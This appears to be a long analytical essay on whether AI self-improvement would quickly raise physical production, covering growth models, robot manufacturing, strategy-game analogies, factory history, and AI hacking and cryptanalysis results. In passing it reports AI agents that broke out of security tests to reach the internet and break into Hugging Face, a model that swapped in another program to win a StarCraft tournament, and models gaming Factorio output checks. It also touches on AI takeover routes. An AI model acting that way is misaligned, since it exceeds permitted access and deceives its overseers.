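Binder's central result in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* is a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years, assuming factories run at the pace of a national emergency. The estimate allows for construction delays and more expensive mining. If people consume just under half of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing has only a modest effect, because robots make up so little of the total.

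The economy doesn't grow like this today because extra factories are no use without extra people to staff them, a limit that robots would remove. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

The change would still take years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* points out that the US could not switch straight to rapid growth because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Physical goods would get more expensive at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction crews.

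Building times become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose capital would grow at a rate k if new factories opened instantly, but they actually take L years to open. The factories opening today come from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller, so the true growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL)

With a delay of one year and k = 1, the economy doubles in about 15 months. If the factories become ten times as productive, so that k = 10, it doubles in just under 5 months, which is about three times as fast. Without the delay, the same productivity gain would make growth ten times as fast, with a doubling time of 25 days. The economy could therefore double in days only if factories could be built in days, no matter how good the software that designs them is.

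One reader of Part 1 thinks the most advanced chips could be the real bottleneck, since their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required and that the industry can make up for longer lead times by increasing production, but grants that the tables might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger sector. This is a weakness of the tables, which measure average flows of money between industries and so can't show that everyone depends on one kind of machine that only a few people know how to build.

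Binder also assumes that AI can already do all human work. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses different assumptions about robots and gets a very different result. In its numerical example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap depends on an assumption about how much more computing physical tasks need, so it isn't a forecast. But the example does show that Binder's calculation could be entirely correct and the outcome it describes could still be most of a century away.

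### Machines that make machines

A robot arm that welds car bodies doesn't produce more robot arms. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, separate this kind of production, where people organise the building of each robot, from a future kind in which existing robots do a significant share of the work. They propose a test for when robots would start to multiply by themselves:

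P(a) = (r/δ) × e^(Ka)

Here r is the number of new robots that each existing robot initially helps to produce per year, δ is the fraction of robots that wears out each year, and a is the number of robots in billions. K measures how much more productive each robot becomes as the total grows. The robot population sustains itself only if P is above 1.

For example, suppose each robot accounts for 0.05 new robots a year, while a tenth of all robots wear out each year. P starts at 0.5, so the robots would slowly disappear without human-run factories. If K is 2, P reaches 1 at about 350 million robots, and after that the population can grow without people. Nobody has data on r or K because no robots yet reproduce like this. Zaccone and colleagues find that the date when robots would outnumber people varies enormously with the assumptions.

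Forethought expects a network of factories to reproduce collectively, with each factory making parts for machines that make other parts. Individual robots probably won't copy themselves. Collective reproduction is easier because no single machine has to do everything, but the network has to be nearly complete before it can run without people. A machine shop, for example, can make most of its own steel parts but not the chips that control its tools. Even robots that made 99% of their own parts would have to wait for someone else to supply the rest.

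Binder answers that if people have to keep doing one task in 20, the workers whom robots replace in the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This is convincing for tasks that most people can learn, but less so for maintaining the machines that print advanced chips, because a cashier would need years to learn the work.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, examines the practical obstacles to expanding robot production. It assumes that humans run the expansion and mostly leaves out robots building robots. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually at least two years in the West. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the world currently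 makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of them.

Sudden demand has sped up production in the past. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. But even with wartime urgency and government money, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

If demand for humanoid robots soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Running them would take only 40,000 to 120,000 people, so a shortage of workers wouldn't stop the first wave. Ten million robots working around the clock could put in as many hours as about 40 million full-time workers. That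 would transform some industries, but it is a small fraction of the world's workforce.

### Ordinary work instead of research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will matter mainly by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, and much less by automating research.

American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research and development accounted for roughly 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more money in automating work generally than in automating research.

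The one-fifth figure probably understates research's contribution to growth. A factory can buy better equipment only because someone invented it, but much of the resulting growth is attributed to the purchase in the statistics. Erdil and Barnett accept that the benefits of research could be underestimated, but they doubt that correcting for this would make research the main source of growth.

Their other argument is that research takes more than abstract reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. The most important task was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. An AI that could do the whole job would need so many different abilities that it could already do most other jobs, so they expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it fully automates research.

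AI research may be an exception. GovAI expects it to be automated earlier than most work because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that know it better than anyone. Events so far fit this view better than Erdil and Barnett's, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories while most other jobs still need people. But Erdil and Barnett were writing about full automation of research in general, which hasn't happened, and a chemist's work still looks much like that of the medical scientist they describe.

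In a 2025 interview with Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. If this is right, a self-improvement loop needs wide deployment to have its largest effects, but not necessarily robots, because AI can reach ordinary work such as accounting and call-centre support through a computer.

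### What the economy shows in 2026

Robots still play a small role in turning software gains into physical output. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but the robots were mostly used for research and marketing because they could do little useful work. Production of robotic arms, which factories buy because they are useful, was doubling only about every eight years.

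Productivity figures show little sign of a technology boom, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. American output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, but companies can raise output per hour without better technology, by running existing equipment harder or buying more. CSIS cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes these effects, and it rose by only 0.07%.

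The San Francisco measure is noisy from year to year, so a single reading of 0.07% doesn't rule out an effect from AI, but it does make a large one unlikely. METR found that the pace had doubled at Anthropic, which suggests that the loop can speed up considerably before the rest of the economy does. The formula predicts this when AI handles only a small part of most work.

Building data centres has had a more visible effect. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere. This growth comes from building computers, so it is not evidence that the computers are useful.

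AI's own output is harder to see in these statistics. Import AI, a newsletter, summarises a paper that values the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, which is less than 1% of GDP. Adjusted for quality, its output was growing by about 2,600%, or 27-fold, a year. If a company makes 27 times as much of something but charges a twentieth of the old price, its sales rise by only 35%. GDP can therefore miss a large increase in AI output, but a 27-fold increase doesn't mean people are 27 times better off.

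Binder and Forethought describe what happens after AI can do nearly all human work, so none of this refutes them. It does weaken the case for expecting better AI models to raise physical output within months.

### Delay and danger

If physical production lagged behind software progress, people would have time to notice what AI can do and prepare for it. Forethought thinks that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a slower industrial explosion would postpone them. It would also leave AI dependent for longer on human workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

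AI software can keep improving even if robot factories are delayed. If its efficiency doubles every year and the factories arrive four years later than expected, the first ones will run on software 16 times as efficient as it would have been without the delay. The AI could also use those years to design the factories and plan the order in which to build them. Production would start later but might then grow faster, leaving less time to correct mistakes once AI could act on a large scale.

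The lag between software gains and physical output can add to the danger. GovAI gives the example of an AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by copying itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each patient. These steps delay the defence more than the attack. GovAI thinks defenders have a better chance in computer security, where both sides can move at the speed of software.

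Owners of powerful AI also have strong reasons to connect it to production, because doing so brings military strength and much of the profit. When output doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes" even if most governments banned the robots.

That seems right about a permanent ban but hasty about a delay. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China kept building them. Germany's decision didn't stop nuclear power, but national decisions like it have affected where nuclear power spread and changed the timing by decades. A similar delay for robot factories could be valuable if people used the time to make the software safer.

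### Watching laboratories or watching production

GovAI wants governments to start with the laboratories. Companies use their best systems internally first, so AI could take over most of their research without anyone outside noticing. Its proposals include:

- regular reports on how much research AI does, how companies divide their computing capacity and what goes wrong
- independent tests of AI systems before companies use them internally
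- outside inspectors based inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants
- ways to slow down or pause automated research, with requirements that companies must meet before they expand it

The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, accepts that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. It still says governments should prepare in advance, since an intelligence explosion could move faster than normal policymaking.

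Erdil and Barnett would put more effort into tracking ordinary abilities, such as using office software, than into tracking research skill. They expect AI's effects to be widespread and obvious, with several waves of job losses before any explosive growth, so the public would have plenty of warning. Reed's doubts about the focus on internal models support the same approach. On this view, the signs to watch are the jobs AI takes over and the machinery it controls.

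This approach would work well for an industrial explosion, but it could miss harm that begins inside a laboratory. GovAI describes a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking separate security tests. They found a way to communicate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have seen this coming from employment statistics or factory inspections.

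Governments could monitor both AI laboratories and industrial production, but if they have to choose where to start, the case for the laboratories is stronger. Anyone with satellite images and trade records can spot 20 new robot factories or a surge in orders for precision gears. But a few companies hold the evidence about automated research, and even METR's public report on Anthropic leaves much of it out.

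## Strategy games and factory automation as analogies

Nobody has yet seen a self-improving AI system use its software to build factories on a large scale, so people reason by analogy. They often compare this process to strategy games, in which players split their resources between research and production, or to companies' earlier attempts to automate factories.

### Splitting a budget between research and production

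In a real-time strategy game, each player starts with a few workers and a building or two on a mostly hidden map. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research into upgrades, such as better armour for every soldier. A player usually wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players act at the same time instead of taking turns. StarCraft, the game of this kind that AI researchers have studied most, advances 24 times a second whether or not the players have decided what to do (Robertson and Watson, 2014, *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*).

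Suppose a player has a budget of 600. Each unit of soldiers costs 10, each upgrade costs 100, and each upgrade multiplies the strength of every unit by 1.5. With k upgrades, the army's total strength is

(60 − 10k) × 1.5^k

| Upgrades | Units | Strength per unit | Strength of the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.25 | 90 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.4 | 101 |
| 4 | 20 | 5.1 | 101 |
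| 5 | 10 | 7.6 | 76 |
| 6 | 0 | 11.4 | 0 |

A player who spends everything on research has no army and loses to anyone with a single soldier. This case best fits the claim that software needs physical production to matter. But a player who buys only soldiers also does badly, because 20 or 30 upgraded units are stronger than 60 ordinary ones.

Research becomes even more valuable with a larger budget. With 1,200 to spend, buying nine or ten upgrades is best and gives a strength of about 1,153, compared with 120 for an army without upgrades. The player still buys only 20 or 30 units. The share of the budget spent on production shrinks but never falls to zero.

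This result depends on upgrades staying cheap. If each upgrade costs twice as much as the last, a player with 600 should buy just one, for a strength of 75. Buying a second would reduce the strength to 67.5 because less money would be left for the army. Whether research is worth most of the budget therefore depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, as it does in the software loop.

The timing of an attack also matters. Suppose two players each earn 100 a minute, and the first buys three upgrades before any soldiers while the opponent buys only soldiers. After three minutes, the first player has no army and the opponent has 30 soldiers. After four minutes the opponent leads 40 to 34, but a minute later the first player leads 68 to 50. The opponent can therefore win easily by attacking early, but will probably lose by waiting. If AI development works like this, people would have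 the most power over a system while it was still doing research, and could lose that power quickly once production began.

The zero in the table also assumes that players pay for all their soldiers. In StarCraft's expansion, Brood War, one kind of unit can take permanent control of enemy units. If a player with six upgrades captured 10 of an opponent's 60 basic units and could upgrade them, the captured units would have a strength of 114 against the opponent's remaining 50. Software that broke into other people's machines would similarly gain hardware without paying for it.

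### AlphaStar's practice matches

The best-known AI system for these games is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. It first learned to imitate people from about 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then had many versions of it play one another for 44 days, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main versions. Without such opponents, a system that practises against itself can repeatedly learn to beat its latest strategy while forgetting how to beat an older one.

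AlphaStar got so much practice because computers can run many copies of the game at once, faster than people play it. In an early version, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft II in two weeks. The agents also practised in the real game, so what worked in training worked in a match under the same rules.

Researchers working on the original StarCraft couldn't fast-forward the game or start it from an arbitrary position, so they wrote a simulator that left out details such as collisions between soldiers. Robertson and Watson describe a system that won every battle against the game's built-in AI in this simulator but only 84% of them in the real game. It did worst in battles that required hit-and-run tactics. If leaving out a few details of a video game can make this much difference, designs from a simulated chemical plant will need a lot of testing in a real one.

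Even training in an exact simulator didn't prepare AlphaStar for every opponent. Earlier versions had won ten games in a row against two professionals, but in January 2019 one of those players beat a newer version in an exhibition match. He kept sending a small raiding party into AlphaStar's base, and each time AlphaStar pulled its army back to deal with it, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

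### Building factories in Factorio

Factorio is closer to physical production. The player crash-lands on a planet and has to mine ore, build machines and connect them into a factory that can make a rocket. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) estimate in *Factorio Learning Environment* that one launch takes about ten million units of raw material. A rocket component can require more than 60 connected machines, and one misplaced machine can halt the whole factory.

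Players soon learn that faster machines often don't increase output. A basic conveyor belt carries 15 items a second, and a gear takes two iron plates, so one belt of plates is enough for at most 7.5 gears a second. A player who researches faster assembling machines still gets 7.5 gears a second until they lay another belt. The second belt needs more furnaces, which need more ore, and eventually the nearest mine runs out. Amdahl's law describes the same effect for a whole economy.

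Research in Factorio also uses up physical goods. Laboratories consume "science packs" that the factory has to manufacture, and each level of research requires roughly twice the resources of the one before. Factorio therefore has no equivalent of a software loop that keeps improving while the stock of chips stays fixed. The game illustrates the idea that progress depends on production, but it can't be evidence for it, because the designers built that dependence into the rules.

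Hopkins and colleagues turned the game into a test for language models, which play by writing short Python programs. The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed only 7 of 24 construction tasks. The models often put machines too close together to connect them, or broke a working part of the factory while trying to extend it. In one run, GPT-4o made the same programming mistake 78 times in a row.

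In a second test, the models had to build the largest factory they could. Only Claude consistently invested in research. After it unlocked and installed electric drills, its production score rose from 200,000 to 300,000. This fits the worked example, in which some research beats none. But Claude was also the best model at building things, so research doesn't explain its whole lead.

Results have improved quickly since then. *Multi-Agent Factorio*, an update to the test, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the success rate on the construction tasks from 21.9% to 29.1%. The project's website, *Factorio Learning Environment*, reports that models succeeded at some of the harder half of the tasks for the first time in September 2025. However, many models reached the required output by carrying materials by hand or stockpiling goods in chests. To catch this, the test makes a model leave its factory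 alone for 60 seconds before measuring the output.

The website predicted that Factorio would remain a hard test for the foreseeable future. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game, launching a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time on a map without enemies (Madden, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*). The previous model, GPT-5.5, had failed to use conveyor belts at all. Sol still couldn't connect some of the later parts of its factory, so it kept carrying supplies between them. In a real factory, it would have needed people or robots to do this.

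Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, even when agents can get a lot of it quickly. In *Factoriax*, Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão (2026) built a simplified game in the style of Factorio that can run 500,000 complete attempts in about eight minutes on a single chip. They trained ten agents by trial and error, each for the equivalent of about five million attempts. The agents learned to mine ore and to craft and place machines, but never arranged the machines into a working factory. On average they reached 17.7 of 25 goals and stopped improving after the first 15% of training. A hand-written script reached all 25 goals on every map the researchers tried.

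The researchers deliberately gave no reward for connecting the machines correctly, so the agents had to find a working layout largely by luck. The agents were also tiny neural networks with none of a language model's general knowledge. The experiment is weak evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol could learn, but it shows that a fast simulator needs a score that rewards steps towards the goal.

### The natives in the way

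In Factorio, insect-like natives inhabit the planet and attack when the player's factory pollutes their territory. In *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*, a player describes trying hard not to hurt them. The player switched to solar power early and looked for iron far from their colonies, but the only known oil field was in the middle of one, and finding another took a long time. Then natives near an iron mine began attacking increasingly often. So many died in the attacks that the player started to think wiping out their small settlement might even be merciful. The player resisted the temptation, but then got distracted and died in the game.

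This player was tempted despite caring about the natives, and an AI system that pursued only output would have no reason to resist. The production score that Hopkins and colleagues use includes the value of everything the factory makes but not what happens to the natives. They suggest using the game to study *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources and territory. There were no natives in Madden's run, so we can't use it to judge how Sol would have treated them.

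The critic Kyle Kukshtel notes in *Imagining the technological singularity with Factorio* (2016) that the game's natives and a player who builds nothing can live in peace indefinitely. This fits the view that AI without factories is harmless, and suggests that giving AI factories would make it more dangerous as well as more useful. But Factorio has no hospital or bank computers to break into, so it leaves out the ways software could do harm without building anything.

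The forum essay also argues that slow growth isn't very reassuring. It describes the novel *Accelerando*, in which AI and enhanced humans agree to leave Earth alone while they use up the rest of the solar system, then dismantle Earth too a few decades later. The novel illustrates how a slow expansion could have the same result as a fast one, though it can't show that this is likely.

### Plans that fail on contact

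Reed uses Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game of space conquest and negotiation, to illustrate why an isolated AI system would struggle in the outside world. He spends weeks before each game reading strategy threads and planning every round. About five minutes in, his plan no longer predicts anything. By the second round his fleets are gone, and the players he had hoped to ally with are conquering his home system. He expects an AI system that has spent a year improving itself in a data centre to fare similarly once it gets out.

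Reed also mentions Dominion, a popular card game that Claude writes convincing advice about but doesn't play very well. He argues that language models learn to produce advice that looks good, which is different from learning to win. This weakness seems easy to fix, though. Dominion's rules don't change and are simple to program, so a system could play millions of games against itself inside a data centre.

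Twilight Imperium is harder to practise alone because it has more than two players. In a two-player game like StarCraft, one side's gain is the other's loss. From an even position, a perfect strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, so a system can in principle find it by playing only against itself. With three or more players, the winner may be whoever persuades the others to cooperate. No strategy is guaranteed to do well, because the others can always gang up on the player using it.

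Experiments with Diplomacy, a board game about alliances before the First World War, support this distinction. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent only by having it play against itself, in a version where players can't send messages. They found that its style of play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. A year later, Meta's Cicero, which had learned from records of human games and conversations, negotiated with people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

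These results support Reed's view that a system can't learn to deal with people by playing only against itself. They support his conclusion less, because Cicero got much of what it needed from old records. His defeats are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he plays rarely and has had little practice changing his plans during a game.

### What games leave out

A game's program is a perfect simulator of the game, but nobody has a perfect simulator of a steelworks.

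In these games, the player spends a fixed amount of resources on research and always gets the promised upgrade. If each upgrade in the worked example had only a 50% chance of working, the best strategy would give an average strength of 62.5, compared with 60 for buying no research, so research would lose almost all of its advantage. Real research can also lead to discoveries that nobody had listed in advance, which these games don't allow.

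Thinking may also take no time in a game. *OntoAct* (2026) tests how well AI agents repair broken factories in Factorio. Inspecting a machine takes 5 seconds of game time and replacing one takes 15, but the time the model spends thinking doesn't count. An agent could therefore think for an hour while the factory stood still, whereas in a real plant a furnace might go cold in that time.

Failure also costs little in games. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agents died 605 times, or about once every three minutes. In Minecraft, a survival and building game, players who die usually reappear and carry on. The agents used an estimated $520 of computing, so the deaths cost almost nothing, whereas a company that destroyed a real machine every three minutes would soon run out of money.

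Recovering from a setback can be hard even in a game. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but spent several of those hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up.

These differences make the real world harder for AI than a game, but the real world is also easier in that it offers more options. A StarCraft player can't hire the opponent's soldiers or rewrite the rules, while an AI agent with access to a computer can do more than play the game. In a StarCraft tournament in October 2026, entrants had to write programs that played for them. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was struggling, so it reportedly downloaded one of the best human-written programs and ran that instead of its own.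 The organisers reversed the change, but outside a tournament there may be no organiser to notice.

### Robots at General Motors and Tesla

Evidence from real factories avoids many of these problems. In the 1980s, General Motors, then the world's largest carmaker, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and machinery, including thousands of robots, many of which didn't work well together. Journalists later described robots at its Detroit-Hamtramck plant that painted each other instead of the cars.

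Meanwhile, the company ran a factory in Fremont, California, jointly with Toyota. This factory had far less new technology and mostly employed people who had worked for General Motors at the same site. Toyota reorganised the work so that employees could suggest improvements and stop the line to fix a problem. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that assembling a car there took 19 hours of labour, compared with 31 at a conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts, and that the cars had about a third as many defects.

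General Motors had plenty of factories, machines and money but lacked a good way to organise them. In the terms of the strategy game, it had bought too many units and too few upgrades. People sometimes cite the company as a warning that clever technology can't replace practical experience, but better software might have been what it needed, provided the software had learned how a car factory works.

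Tesla tried to automate much of Model 3 production at its Fremont factory. It planned to make 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017, but made only about 2,400 in the whole last quarter of that year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that a complicated network of conveyor belts hadn't worked and that the company had removed it. In April 2018 he called the excessive automation his mistake and added that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, after adding an assembly line in a large tent where people did more of the work.

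One of the machines that failed was supposed to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Robots are good at gripping rigid parts that are always in the same position, but the mats were floppy and hard to pick up. Musk later said he had asked what the mats were for. The battery team thought they reduced noise, and the noise team thought they prevented fires. Tesla then recorded the sound inside one car with the mats and one without, found no difference, and stopped using the mats.

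A self-improvement loop might well have suggested removing the mats, since the idea needed no new machinery. Confirming that this was safe still required a test with a real car and a microphone, but the test was cheap and saved Tesla from solving a difficult robotics problem. Good reasoning can sometimes remove the need for a slow physical step without speeding it up.

Kant (2025), in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, describes a more general reason why heavily automated factories struggle. More efficient systems tend to be less flexible. An assembly line makes one product faster than a person can, but a person can switch to another product more easily. Kant hopes that AI agents can reduce this trade-off and proposes training them in Factorio, where researchers can change the goal or break part of the factory to see how well an agent adapts. He expects that fully automated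 physical projects will also need general-purpose robots, which he thinks may be a bottleneck in the near term.

### Factories without workers

Some factories already run with almost nobody inside. People call them "lights-out" or "dark" factories because robots don't need lighting. Near Mount Fuji, the robot maker Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks without supervision. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a highly automated factory in Beijing in 2024 that can make about ten million phones a year.

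These factories show that production doesn't always need people on the factory floor. It doesn't always need advanced AI either, since Fanuc managed this long before today's AI models existed. Each factory makes a stable product from standard parts. Its owners can design both the product and the building around what robots do well, and they make enough units to cover the cost.

People still design the products, repair the machines and, in other factories, make many of the parts. Even Fanuc's robots, which come closest to reproducing themselves, can't make the chips they run on.

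### Forty years of electric motors

New technology can take decades to raise output even when it works well. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David studied why American factories took so long to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899. Their share passed half around 1920, and productivity growth in manufacturing didn't surge until the 1920s.

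A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long metal shafts along the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below, so all the machines stopped when the engine did. Machines that needed the most power had to be close to the engine, so owners built upwards to keep the shafts short.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how anyone worked. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed and put the whole factory on one floor. David found that the spread of these motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

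Many companies are now at an early stage with AI, adding it to jobs and procedures they designed for people. David's study suggests the weak productivity figures of 2026 are compatible with very large gains later. It doesn't show that those gains will come, because some technologies never have an effect as large as electricity's. It also doesn't show that they will take 40 years.

### Factories that could redesign themselves

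The main weakness of these historical comparisons is that the earlier technologies couldn't help people work out how to use them. An electric motor couldn't suggest a better floor plan, and when General Motors' robots painted each other, they couldn't diagnose the fault. Engineers and managers had to find the problems themselves, and often had to learn the same lessons separately in each factory. An AI system might read every machine's fault reports, test thousands of layouts in a simulator and send the best one to every factory its owner runs.

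This could greatly shorten the part of the delay that came from not knowing what to do. That part was large for electricity, because architects had to learn to design single-storey factories and managers had to learn to run them. An AI system would still have to deal with errors in its simulator, like the researchers whose StarCraft system won only 84% of its real battles, but it could use each factory's results to correct the simulator for the next one.

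The rest of the delay was mostly financial. David points out that owners had good reason to keep using old buildings and steam engines that still worked. Even knowing the perfect floor plan in 1900 wouldn't have made it profitable to tear down a sound four-storey factory. Fast-growing industries switched to electric motors sooner because they were putting up new buildings anyway. If AI follows the same pattern, its first large effects on production will come in industries that are already building a lot, such as chips and data centres. These industries also supply the self-improvement loop.

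## How software reaches the physical world without robots of its own

New factories take years to build, but the world already has plenty of pumps, trucks, laboratories and weapons. Many run on software, and most of the rest have human operators who act on what they read on a screen. An AI system could have large physical effects by using this equipment, without building any of its own. It could break into computer networks, move money, advise people who already rely on its output, or persuade people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.

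### Computer networks

An attacker who controls a computer also controls whatever it runs, whether that is a filing system or a water pump. People have done a lot of damage this way without AI. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, among the most damaging cyberattacks of the past decade. WannaCry forced English hospitals and GP practices to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk, which halted some of its ports without anyone touching the cranes. Maersk's staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

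Such attacks require finding a flaw in a program and building an *exploit*, a way to use the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free AI use to look for them. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already searched with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. IAPS nevertheless considers flaw-finding the model's most important advance. The curl result favours Epoch AI's more cautious view, though curl is only one program and had been unusually well checked.

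*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It couldn't finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. Epoch AI notes that the institute has since reported 3 successes in 10 attempts on the second simulation too.

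The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that it can take over small, poorly protected networks once someone has given it access, but not that it could beat a good security team. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that such models worked best with a skilled person in charge. A security executive pointed out that criminal hackers already have those skills.

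Newer models are probably more capable. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first gave only trusted testers access to its strongest abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in a letter that organisations such as hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for attacks using AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, but they also know best what unreleased models can do.

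### Weaknesses in cryptography

Even flawless software relies on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. For example, a machine can check a *digital signature* to confirm that an update came from its manufacturer. Someone who could forge the signature could make the machine accept false instructions.

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature method that the US standards agency NIST was considering for protection against future quantum computers. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Mythos Preview worked together, using published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the key idea as unworkable, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they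 agreed that it did. The researcher supervising them wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on managing the project. The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing.

The attack roughly halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times less. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026).

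People had nearly found the attack themselves. The cryptographer Daan van Gent, who had been working on a similar attack, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later that week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks choosing the right direction is harder than taking the last step. This limits what the result shows about the model's originality, but an attacker needs only the last step.

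A self-improvement loop could do this kind of work in isolation, because the agents could check their idea by running it on a test key. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, was harder to check because nobody can run it in practice. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right.

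On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's newer standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

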